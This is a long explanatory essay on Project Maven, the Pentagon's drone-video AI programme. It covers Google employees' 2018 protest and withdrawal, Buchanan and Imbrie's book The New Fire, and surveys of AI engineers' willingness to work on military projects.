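# The New Fire on Project Maven and the Dispute Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon

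## What was Project Maven, and why did Google's employees object to it?

*The New Fire: War, Peace, and Democracy in the Age of AI* (MIT Press, 2022), by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how democracies and autocracies use artificial intelligence. The book's example on the democratic side is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that Google left after its employees protested in 2018. Ringquist (2024), in a review also titled *The New Fire*, reports that the book contrasts this with China's policy of compelling civilian technology companies to serve the state.

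### More video than anyone could watch

By 2017 the Pentagon, the US defence ministry, was collecting far more drone video than its staff could watch. Allen (2017), an analyst of military AI, described teams who worked around the clock and still got through only a fraction of one drone's output. Analysts spent much of their time counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Nobody watched most of the footage, even though it could be very important. After a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, for example, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted the bomb and where that person had gone.

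Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps colonel and intelligence officer, had the idea of using a machine for the first pass through drone video. A colleague of his paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the programme. The model's demo put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. It persuaded Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defence, who founded Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to speed up or automate the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State, starting with software that could detect objects, classify them and raise alerts. Jack Shanahan,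 an Air Force lieutenant general, directed the team and Cukor led it. Allen adds that outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do no great harm.

Maven used computer vision with deep neural networks. People first label each truck, building or person in a large set of images by hand; Maven's labellers had done more than 150,000 images by December 2017. A network then adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the human labels. Given new video, it draws a box around anything it classifies as one of the types of object it was trained on, and attaches a confidence level. An analyst reviews the box and decides what to do. Maven began with 38 classes of object, and Cukor told a conference that summer that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the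 Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

Accounts of the first results differ. Allen reported strong praise from users in December 2017. But according to Kraus, Manson found that special operators in Somalia considered the first algorithms useless and disconnected them. The software later became more helpful, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Manson's account is probably more reliable, because she drew on hundreds of interviews, while Allen was writing within weeks of the first deployment.

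Google seems to have taken on a harder problem than the project's smaller vendors. In November 2017 Shanahan told OTH (2018), the military journal Over the Horizon, that four small vendors were writing algorithms for ordinary drone video, while a big internet company worked on wide-area imagery, from a sensor that captures scenes too large for analysts to examine in full. He did not name the company, but Google's employees later described Google's work in the same terms. Google publicly described its role as a modest one, supplying open-source TensorFlow tools, its standard machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) draws on internal papers that describe something closer to custom engineering. A Google team visited an Air Force base to meet the analysts who would use the product,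 worked with the military on its interface, and considered how to handle "more challenging use-cases".

### From the contract to the withdrawal

Google signed the Project Maven contract in September 2017. Aileen Black, who worked on its defence sales team, told colleagues that the deal would bring the company $15 million over 18 months and that she expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. The contract was made through an intermediary, ECS Federal, which kept Google's name hidden.

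A few senior engineers knew about the project and objected early. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that most employees found out only in late February 2018, after a colleague posted about it without permission on Google's internal social network. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) made the project public on 6 March. At a company-wide meeting that month, a woman who had left the Pentagon to avoid working on military technology asked how she could tell management that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, answered that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice.

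Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, demanding that he cancel Maven and adopt a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times published the letter on 4 April, when it had some 3,000 signatures, according to Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, which reprinted the text. ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, written by academics soon afterwards, put the number at more than 3,100. By the middle of May, Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 and Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) more than 4,000. Kowitt's final figure is nearly 5,000. The figures differ at least partly because people kept signing.

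At a town hall in April, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract before it had ethical principles in place, and promised that it would do no more work of this kind without them (Fortune, 2018). In May, about a dozen employees resigned in protest. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do work this sensitive. Others objected more to Google's executives, who they felt had stopped listening.

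On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Pichai later played down the pressure, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. Greene's explanation fits the sequence of events better.

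Six days after her announcement Google published its AI Principles. Most of the document sets out seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. The part that bore on Maven came near the end, where Google listed the AI it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where the risk of harm was material, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks);
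- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- technologies for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose runs against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

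This was much less than the employees had asked for. The rules might not even have excluded Maven, since the principal purpose of a tool that labels vehicles is to identify them, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many steps one allows between the label and the missile. Greene (2018) settled the matter with a separate promise, in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, that Google would not seek follow-on contracts for Maven. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025.

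The Principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped its bid for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it was unsure that the work would comply with them, though Fortune (2018) notes that Google also disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one supplier. Google's break with Maven was less complete. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another company would take over and would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Kraus reports that the Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms, maintained by a different company, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

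### The employees' arguments and the replies

"We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the employees' letter began. They argued that an engineer who builds a tool that finds a person for a drone crew shares responsibility for what the crew does next, even if somebody else takes the final step. Google, they wrote, could not "outsource" moral responsibility to third parties. Even someone who wasn't a pacifist could hold this view if they thought some American drone strikes were wrong, since Google would have no say over which strikes its software served.

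Google replied that the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Shanahan still insisted in November 2019 that Maven was not a weapons project, according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019). Both replies concern who fires the weapons, which the employees had not disputed. Breaking Defense (2019), covering the same remarks, observed that the analysis could find targets for other forces to strike. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported that, by the Pentagon's own announcement, intelligence analysts had already used Maven for drone strikes against the Islamic State.

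Google's better reply, which it made too little of, was that the contract would help save lives. Greene wrote that this was its "overarching intent", but in 2018 Google gave its staff no evidence that the work would do so. If better identification keeps a crew from killing a bystander, then refusing to help also leads to deaths. A member of the Maven team later made this charge about a strike that killed ten civilians during the American withdrawal from Kabul. The military had carried out the strike without Maven's help, and he blamed Google's resistance for the delay in putting AI on drone video. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, but it holds only if the software is accurate and commanders use it to strike more carefully, not simply more often. Early on, the software was not accurate. Kraus quotes a Google engineer who had opposed the contract and complained that people always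 promise to save lives and "don't really specify how". He thinks her complaint is easy to answer in principle, since software can spot civilians whom people miss, but he concedes that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

Another argument was that if the tools were open source, anyone could download them, and the Pentagon could keep using them whatever Google did. This is a strong point for someone who cares only about outcomes, and the later use of Google's algorithms supports it. But it doesn't answer the complicity argument, which is about what Google's engineers should themselves take part in.

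Greene had also assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that this excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that the military could easily use the software for those tasks once it had been delivered. Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Ireland who quit over Maven, told Kowitt that the company was building "several steps toward killer drones". The worry is technical as much as moral, because a system that has found a vehicle, put a box around it and fixed its position on a map has done much of what a strike requires. The remaining steps are to decide whether it is the right vehicle and whether to hit it.

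Maven's officers said that the remaining step was a long one. Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", and Shanahan told OTH that he wanted to give analysts time to think, not replace them. This was fair enough in 2017 as a description of machines that choose and fire by themselves, but not of machines that help people choose. In the OTH interview, Shanahan also said that tying detections to map coordinates "will allow for targeting", and he listed targeting among the problems he meant to take up after video. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects, and Maven did grow into targeting software. Greene conceded in June 2018 that Google could not control all downstream uses of its technology. The employees were right on this point,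 and some of the evidence was already in print, since OTH had published the interview two days before their letter appeared in the press.

The employees also argued that Google, unlike an ordinary defence contractor, depends on the trust of billions of users, most of them outside the United States. Asaro, a supporter of the employees, asked whether such a company should use its technology "to bolster one country's military dominance". Kowitt reports that talk of helping "our" military did not always persuade Google's workforce, which was also spread around the world. The issue was allegiance more than privacy, since Maven, as the letter described it, used footage from government drones and not anything users had supplied.

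Walker eventually addressed this objection directly. "We are a proud American company," he said in November 2019, as quoted by Roll Call (2019), and he declared Google committed to the defence of the United States and its allies and to the safety of the world. His answer was honest, but it granted the premise of the objection. Users in countries outside those alliances learn from it whose side Google is on, and get no further reason to trust the company. The employees had a weaker case when they predicted that Maven would "irreparably damage" Google's brand and its ability to hire. About a dozen people resigned, and a year later Google and its parent Alphabet had more than 100,000 employees. But Google left the project before anyone could test the prediction, and its executives had shared the fear. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues in September 2017 that the contract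 was "red meat to the media".

Employees also objected to the secrecy, a complaint that even someone who approved of Maven could make. Google had encouraged its staff to question what the company built, but they couldn't question a project they didn't know existed. "It was such a betrayal," Laura Nolan said. The concealment was deliberate. Black's emails mention terms that prevented press releases without mutual consent, and note that the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without Google's approval. Black thought the news would get out and asked whether it would be better for Google to release it on its own terms. When it did get out, Greene told a town hall that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, though the figure in the emails was $15 million.

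Pichai's defence was that Google had always had confidential projects, and that people had been more likely to hear about them when the company was smaller. This explains why an employee might not know about a new phone, but not why people whose work would feed into a military system should not know what it was for. Shanahan, who had every reason to defend the project, largely agreed with the employees on this point. He said that Google had made a "strategic decision" not to talk about Maven, and that this silence had helped cause the public misunderstanding. He added that the government had been willing to talk, which is only half convincing, because in March 2018 a Pentagon spokesperson had refused to tell Conger and Cameron what Google's role was, saying that Maven did not discuss its contractors.

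Google could have addressed this complaint more easily than the other three, but by Laura Nolan's account the problem got worse. She told Beatrice Nolan in 2026 that after Maven the company shut down many of its internal mailing lists and the internal social network, and that employees now find it harder to organise.

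## What do Buchanan and Imbrie argue?

Buchanan and Imbrie published *The New Fire* in March 2022, three years after Google's Maven contract lapsed. The protest at Google is one of many examples in the book, but it bears on their main concern, which is whether a democracy can keep up with an autocracy in AI and still hold to its values.

Both men finished the book before they went into government, according to the publisher's biographical note. Buchanan had run the CyberAI Project at Georgetown and had written two books on cybersecurity and international politics. Imbrie had written one on the choices facing American foreign policy. By the time *The New Fire* came out, Buchanan was in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Imbrie was in the State Department. Buchanan stayed in the Biden White House for all four years, became its special adviser for AI, and now teaches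 at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Ben Buchanan*. Imbrie was back at Georgetown as a professor by 2024.

Buchanan has also advised Anthropic, the AI company that the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk on 4 March 2026 during a contract dispute (*Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, Arms Control Today, 2026). Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, published in Semafor on 30 May 2025, described him as an adviser who worked on safety and other issues, and listed him separately from the former Biden officials the company had hired. That autumn, in the Foreign Affairs article *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Tantum Collins (2025), a former technology director on Biden's National Security Council, disclosed that Buchanan advised AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic. The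 connection can hardly have shaped *The New Fire*, which Buchanan finished before he joined the White House in 2021, but it is relevant to what he has written since.

### Does AI favour autocracies, and does it favour China?

James Voorhees, who reviewed the book for The Cipher Brief, a national security website, finds two questions running through it: whether autocracies can harness AI better than democracies, and whether China has an advantage over the West. These can have different answers. AI might suit autocracies in general because it makes surveillance cheap, and China might still fall behind for lack of advanced chips. Or China might lead because of its size and its engineers, in which case we would learn little about autocracy from its success.

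In *Forget robots taking jobs, these researchers compare AI to fire*, a five-point summary of their book, Buchanan and Imbrie argue that AI is still young and that democracies can agree on shared norms for its use. They add that democracies have an innovative ecosystem that can determine where the technology goes next. They therefore find it too fatalistic to hold the common and worrying view that autocrats, "unencumbered by ethics", will crush dissent at home with automated surveillance and race ahead with AI-enabled warfare abroad. Ringquist quotes a line that he says they return to repeatedly, that "[t]echnology is not deterministic".

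Buchanan and Imbrie make the modest claim that democracies *can* win, which few people would deny. They reject the fatalist's conclusion without denying that autocrats have fewer scruples. To support a stronger claim, they need a reason to think scruples harm a democracy less than they seem to. Maven is a hard case for them because the Pentagon lost a supplier over the scruples of a few thousand employees.

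Voorhees finds Buchanan and Imbrie's answers even-handed but too easy on China's leader, Xi Jinping. He thinks Xi faces hurdles that could easily stop China from becoming the innovator Xi wants it to be, though he doesn't say what they are. Buchanan has since named one. In 2025 he and Collins called China's inability to make large quantities of advanced AI chips a "devastating disadvantage", made worse by American export controls, though they added that Chinese firms do not lack technical talent. If Voorhees is right, the book's optimism about democracies is better founded than Buchanan and Imbrie realised, but the Pentagon also has less reason to worry when one company stops working with it.

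### Evangelists, warriors and Cassandras

Buchanan and Imbrie sort the people who argue about AI into three camps. Evangelists see AI as a force for good if people manage it well. Warriors may see both good and bad in it, but believe the state must use it for national security. Cassandras, named after the Trojan priestess who foretold disaster, fear that nobody will be able to control what is coming. Frank Diana (2022), summarising the book on his website, notes that the camps compete but sometimes overlap.

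Buchanan and Imbrie link the split between evangelists and warriors to a change in the technology. In the book's second chapter, they write that AI had once been a matter for engineers trying to get the most out of their systems. Better algorithms then "changed who cared about it". Evangelists applied AI to notable scientific problems, while warriors inside governments wanted a strategic edge over rival nations, and the gap between them widened as the power of the algorithms became more obvious. This view is useful for understanding Maven because the same advance in image recognition that excited researchers at Google made Robert Work think a machine could watch drone video.

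An evangelist would probably have regretted Maven as a poor use of rare talent. Buchanan and Imbrie's main example for this camp is AlphaFold, a system from Google's sister company DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind began work on it in 2016 and by 2020 had solved the problem, which might once have taken a doctoral student years for a single protein. Someone who believes AI can do this for medicine would naturally want Google's engineers to work on that instead. According to Voorhees, Buchanan and Imbrie find that many evangelists are biased against the military and national security, and that Google discovered this when it took on Maven.

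A warrior would have argued that the Pentagon had a real problem with unwatched video, that Google could help, and that a rival power would not wait while Google's staff debated the matter. Shanahan and Cukor, who ran Maven, fit this category fairly easily.

A Cassandra would have asked how the software fails. Buchanan and Imbrie describe a system that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from, because one hospital usually had sicker patients. The system was optimising for something close to, but different from, what its designers wanted. Another system, trained to identify cancerous skin lesions, began checking for a ruler in the image, since dermatologists often measure the lesions that worry them. Alert people caught both errors before anyone deployed the systems, but Buchanan and Imbrie say it is impossible to know how many similar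 errors people have missed. A network that labels trucks in drone footage could go wrong in the same way if it learned to recognise the kind of road on which trucks usually appeared in its training images. Its labels would look right until a bus appeared on such a road and was labelled a truck.

The Google employees don't fit neatly into any of the camps. Laura Nolan, who feared that the company was taking steps toward killer drones, reasoned like a Cassandra. But the employees' letter began by objecting to "the business of war", an objection to the customer that would apply equally to a contract for ordinary software. The camps sort people by what they think of AI, so they leave out people who object to what the American military does. "Bias" is also a poor word for a position that its holders had argued at some length. The word may be Voorhees's rather than Buchanan and Imbrie's. Voorhees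 works for the information technology arm of General Dynamics, a large defence contractor.

### Maven set beside China

According to Ringquist, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army's staff college, The New Fire makes its comparison with China in chapter 5, "Inventing" (pages 107 to 134). The chapter contrasts the opposition to Maven with China's strategy of military-civil fusion, which compelled civilian technology companies to serve the state's needs. Voorhees puts it more strongly, writing that the Chinese Communist Party can compel any company to work with the state. Much of the argument depends on whether the party can do this as easily as the contrast implies, which is a question of evidence about China.

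Buchanan and Imbrie discuss Maven in the chapter "Inventing" rather than the following one, "Killing", which covers drones and missiles. This suggests that they see it chiefly as a problem about who makes AI and whom the makers are willing to work for.

Ringquist writes that the opposition to Maven came "from civilian companies". That is wrong, or at least too simple, in Google's case, where managers wanted the contract and employees objected. The difference matters for any government that wants such a company's help, because engineers can resign, refuse to work on a contract their chief executive has signed, or make it so embarrassing that the executive lets it lapse. A democracy therefore has to win over both managers and engineers, who may want different things, while an autocracy that can give orders to a company can presumably control its engineers too.

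### How far may the machines go?

Chapter 6 covers lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves. Voorhees describes the dispute as largely between Cassandras, who argue that nobody can manage the risks, and warriors, who argue that militaries can. The risks include killing people by mistake. A separate moral question is whether a machine should ever make the decision to kill without human involvement. Warriors also argue that China, as an autocracy, has few moral constraints and will gain an advantage if it builds these weapons and the United States does not.

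Ringquist attributes much the same idea to Buchanan and Imbrie themselves, writing that they "assume" autocratic regimes will have fewer qualms than democratic governments about machines that take human life. The two reviewers may be describing different passages, but Ringquist's reading fits Buchanan and Imbrie's summary, where they don't dispute that autocrats lack ethics, only what will follow from it.

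The assumption is plausible as a claim about what governments tell their citizens, but less plausible as a claim about what their armed forces will build. Buchanan and Imbrie give some reason for doubt in their own summary, where they report that top military thinkers, "including in the United States", imagine machine-driven warfare so fast that operating at human speed is a sure way to lose. Some strategists have even proposed giving AI the capability to launch nuclear weapons. Ringquist has a related worry that, although democracies and autocracies have diverged for the present, a security crisis could start a series of justifications that leads to an outcome nobody intended. He gives the example of riots that lead to autonomous systems for crowd control.

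The point about speed also applies to Maven, which Google had defended by pointing to human review. Review slows the system down, and if fighting at human speed loses wars, commanders will be under pressure to shorten or skip it. Keeping human review in place therefore takes more than good intentions.

### What the authors recommend

The last chapter of The New Fire is called "Hope", and Buchanan and Imbrie's summary also ends hopefully. They want democracies to develop shared norms for AI at home and abroad, guarding against bias and preserving civil liberties. They also want democracies' militaries and intelligence agencies to adopt AI in a way that "preserves and enhances democratic values while putting autocracies on the defensive". They therefore agree with the warriors that democracies should build military AI, while sharing much of the Cassandras' concern about how it is done.

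Voorhees thinks the changes they propose would add to advantages that democracies already have. But he objects that the United States has tried some of them before, in education and immigration, and that others are "simply not practical politically". Later events have supported this criticism. In 2025 Buchanan and Collins complained that the Trump administration had announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, the kind most often given to highly skilled immigrants. They cited a preliminary forecast that international enrolment at American universities would fall by 30 to 40 percent that year. They also cited a Georgetown study of research from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70 percent of the top AI researchers based in the United States were born abroad.

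That last figure also creates a difficulty for Buchanan and Imbrie that is unrelated to Congress. They want the country to recruit AI talent from around the world and want that talent to help the Pentagon. A foreign-born engineer may well support American defence, but an appeal to patriotism is a weaker argument for them than for an American-born one. The government would have to offer them some other reason to help.

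### The argument in steps

Together, these pieces suggest an argument about Maven, which is reconstructed below. Buchanan and Imbrie do not set it out in this form in their summary, and neither reviewer does.

1. Private companies hold much of the skill needed to build advanced AI. This is partly inferred. The authors' examples from 2022 point to it, and Buchanan and Collins stated it outright in 2025, when they wrote that scaling up AI "has been essentially a private-sector activity".
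2. An autocracy can compel its companies to serve the state. The authors state this about China, by both reviewers' accounts.
3. A democracy has to persuade them. This is inferred, though it is a short step from the contrast between Maven and China.
4. Companies and their engineers will help only if there are limits on how the state may use their work. This is inferred for the book. Buchanan and Collins later stated something close to it.
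5. Cooperation and restraint therefore support each other, and a democracy's scruples need not put it at a disadvantage. The authors state that a democracy can use AI in its military and keep its values. That each helps to produce the other is an inference.

Buchanan and Imbrie argue that ethical limits would bring in engineers who would otherwise refuse to work with the military. Those engineers could then tell the military where its software fails and help to build systems that stay within the limits. If everyone with doubts leaves, people without doubts will write the software. The most attractive part of the argument is that it gives a warrior a selfish reason to care about ethics.

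The argument's weakest premise is that limits would persuade the people who object. Google's employees asked for a promise that the company would never build warfare technology, and no rule about how the Pentagon uses such technology can satisfy someone who wants none of it built. Limits could persuade only people with narrower objections, such as fear of autonomous weapons or distrust of a secret contract. The strength of the argument depends on how many engineers have these narrower objections.

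Buchanan and Imbrie also draw too sharp a contrast between compelling and persuading. A democratic government can pay well, find a more willing supplier, or punish a company that refuses, as Anthropic says the Pentagon did to it in 2026. And if the main reason for accepting limits is that engineers insist on them, that reason disappears once the government finds engineers who don't. The argument therefore depends on Buchanan and Imbrie's other reason for limits, their view that bias and the loss of civil liberties are bad in themselves.

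### Buchanan's bargain of 2025

After he left the White House, Buchanan returned to the subject in a Foreign Affairs essay with Collins. They argue that the American habit of leaving AI to the private sector has worked well but is reaching its limits. They propose a "grand bargain" in which the government would help AI companies get electricity, foreign talent and protection from foreign spies. In return, the companies would help the military and intelligence agencies use their systems.

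Buchanan and Imbrie use historical examples to argue that companies should agree to help the Pentagon. Ford built B-24 bombers for Roosevelt's government and made money from them, and DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler all profited from their work on the Manhattan Project. They add that France and Britain invented the tank in the First World War but suffered in the Second because Germany was first to master its use. The tank comparison fits Maven fairly well, because America's lead in inventing AI does little for the Pentagon if nobody who understands the technology will help install it.

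The account of China here differs from the one in the reviews of the book. Buchanan and Collins still think that close ties between AI companies and the security services give Beijing an advantage, and they cite the Pentagon's view that Tencent and other large companies are pillars of military-civil fusion. But they describe an exchange in which the companies' systems help the armed forces and the intelligence services, and the state gives the companies policy support, security and industrial secrets stolen from American firms. This is more believable than an account in which the state simply commands the companies, but it weakens the contrast on which the discussion of Maven relies.

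Buchanan and Collins also expect a different kind of reluctance at home. They worry that Silicon Valley's leaders may hold back because the government is slow and technically ignorant, and because their companies have done so well alone. In 2018 it was the engineers who were unwilling, not the executives. The essay addresses questions of conscience mainly through a national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024, while Buchanan and Collins were both serving in the White House. It directed the government to make more use of AI for national security, under strict guardrails against human rights abuses, domestic surveillance and other unethical activity. Buchanan and Collins call these protections "essential to earning the trust of private-sector AI developers and the general public", explicitly linking limits to cooperation, a link that readers of the book's summary have to infer.

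They offer some evidence that cooperation can help with safety too. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested companies' models, and some companies have praised the expertise it offered in return. In one case, it worked with the Department of Energy and Anthropic to test whether advanced models had dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. But a company has much less to fear from voluntary tests of what its models know than from a dispute over how the military uses its product.

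The essay's argument serves the interests of AI companies, which would gain a great deal from cheap power, visas and help against spies. The estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028 comes from Anthropic. Buchanan disclosed his tie to the company in the next sentence, and the argument should be judged on its merits.

The argument's main weakness is that the government writes the guardrails and can stop following them. Trump had not repealed Biden's memorandum when Buchanan and Collins wrote, but they report that he had made little progress on its provisions and had ousted some of the senior experts needed to carry them out. An engineer who agreed to help in 2024 because of those protections would have been relying on the next president as well as on Biden. Google's employees had wanted their own company to set the limits. Buchanan and Collins tell everyone involved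 to expect "constant renegotiation", but they do not say whose limits should prevail when a company's are stricter than the government's.

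## Did the refusal of tech workers weaken American defence?

Buchanan and Imbrie's case for winning engineers over is urgent only if many engineers refuse to help the military and their refusal harms it. The protest that made both seem likely took place at one company, Google, which was only one of Maven's suppliers.

### How many AI workers would refuse?

In the spring of 2020, Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed AI workers about Pentagon-funded work for *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020). The three worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as Buchanan and Imbrie had. They emailed about 4,000 people in six American cities whose LinkedIn profiles listed skills such as machine learning, and 160, or 4 percent, replied. Asked about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 38 percent felt positive, nearly 40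 percent neutral and less than a quarter negative. Only 7 percent felt extremely negative.

Respondents' willingness varied a good deal with the task. Aiken and colleagues showed each respondent one of five imaginary contracts and asked whether they would work on it. 86 percent were willing to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, compared with 42 percent for making American soldiers more effective in battle with augmented-reality headsets. The difference between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant, but the exact percentages are unreliable because only 19 people saw the American battlefield contract, of whom eight were willing.

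Hardly any respondents considered resigning or protesting in public, the way Google's employees did. Across the five contracts, 36 percent would have asked to join the project, 24 percent would have done nothing and 20 percent would have avoided working on it. Such quiet avoidance could leave a military project with a weaker team without ever making the news.

The survey also gives some support to the weakest premise in Buchanan and Imbrie's argument, that limits would win over people who object. Just over 40 percent of respondents said they would be more willing to help if the Pentagon committed more firmly to safety, and a similar share said the same about privacy and bias. Among people who felt negative about Pentagon work, 45 percent would be more willing if it had no combat use, but only 9 percent if foreign adversaries became more threatening. This suggests that warnings about China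 mostly persuade people who were already willing. Published principles had less effect. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI that February, but two-thirds of those asked knew nothing about them. When Aiken and colleagues supplied a link, more than half said the principles made no difference to them, though nearly all the others said they were now more willing.

A larger survey gave similar results. RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022) surveyed engineers at big Silicon Valley companies, graduates of leading computer science departments and staff at defence contractors. It got 1,178 responses, a response rate of 1.1 percent, according to CSET's comparison of the two surveys. Almost all respondents were comfortable with AI that audits accounts, helps after natural disasters, plans supply chains or intercepts an unmanned weapon. They were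 much more worried about AI that recommends lethal force to a human decision-maker, and 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised. iHLS's *AI for Military Uses* repeats RAND's finding that about a third of the respondents from the Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses. Maven falls in the contested middle of this range because it finds things for a person who may then order a strike.

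According to Executive Gov, nearly 90 percent of these engineers thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. But less than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley respondents had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20 percent of the contractors' engineers, so few of them knew the military first-hand. Aiken and colleagues found that people who knew the Pentagon better tended to feel more positive about working for it. This may be because familiarity reduces suspicion, or because people who already like the military seek it out.

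With response rates this low, both surveys could be badly wrong, since someone who despises the military might well delete an email about it. Aiken and colleagues checked for this by removing the references to defence from some invitations. This made no discernible difference to the response rate, but they still call their results a first step. CSET's later comparison also gives different figures for their survey, 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 percent, without explaining the change. Two Pentagon offices paid for RAND's study, according to the Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. That is not a reason to dismiss the study, particularly as its finding on unsupervised weapons is unlikely to have pleased the sponsors.

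Executives are keener than engineers on working with the Pentagon. For a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed 111 decision-makers at AI companies. About 65 percent were at least somewhat comfortable with the Pentagon using their product for lethal purposes, and 11 percent were uncomfortable. Their complaints were mostly about paperwork and money, and 79 percent agreed at least somewhat that a Pentagon contract costs more to carry out than a commercial one. Bowne concludes that ethical worries put companies off less than cost and difficulty do. This is probably right about companies, but a survey of decision-makers would have missed the workers' opposition at Google, where managers were also happy to take the contract.

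The newest evidence is a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, reported in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026). Of the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 48 percent had no concern about the military using their labour and 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned. They ranked ethics below pay, location, work-life balance, workplace culture and professional development when choosing a job. Several who worried about military work said their decision would depend on what their own team did. One would still apply to a company that sold cloud services to the military, but would weigh that before accepting a job. Most of these 90 were Canadian, so the survey is weak evidence about American recruits.

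The students also thought that only 17 percent of their field shared their concern about military work, when 30 percent of the students surveyed did. People who believe they are alone are less likely to organise. At Google in 2018, the objectors could see one another's names on a letter that nearly 5,000 people eventually signed. They made up perhaps one in twenty of the workforce, and they were enough to end the contract. Refusal can therefore be as uncommon as the surveys suggest and still deprive the Pentagon of a supplier.

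### What did Google's exit cost?

Maven grew during the year of the protest. Kraus reports that in 2018 it reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and that Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place.

Palantir, which makes software for combining data from many sources, gained the most. At first, soldiers viewed Maven's detections in whatever program they already used for drone video. In 2018 Cukor began working with Palantir, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and others on a single platform that would show the video, the detections and other data together. Palantir's prototype largely won and became the Maven Smart System. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

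The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020, and used it in earnest after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By May the corps was frequently sending Ukraine what it called "points of interest", a phrase meant to avoid any suggestion that the United States was fighting Russia itself. Each one typically gave a possible target's elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. Ukrainian forces then decided whether to strike. On some days the corps sent Ukraine 70 targets with Maven's help, and its record for a single day was 267.

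The system then spread quickly. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). NATO bought its own version in 2025. By September 2026 more than 100,000 personnel were using the American version, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps has since opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). In December Poland gave Palantir a $300 million contract, according to *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026).

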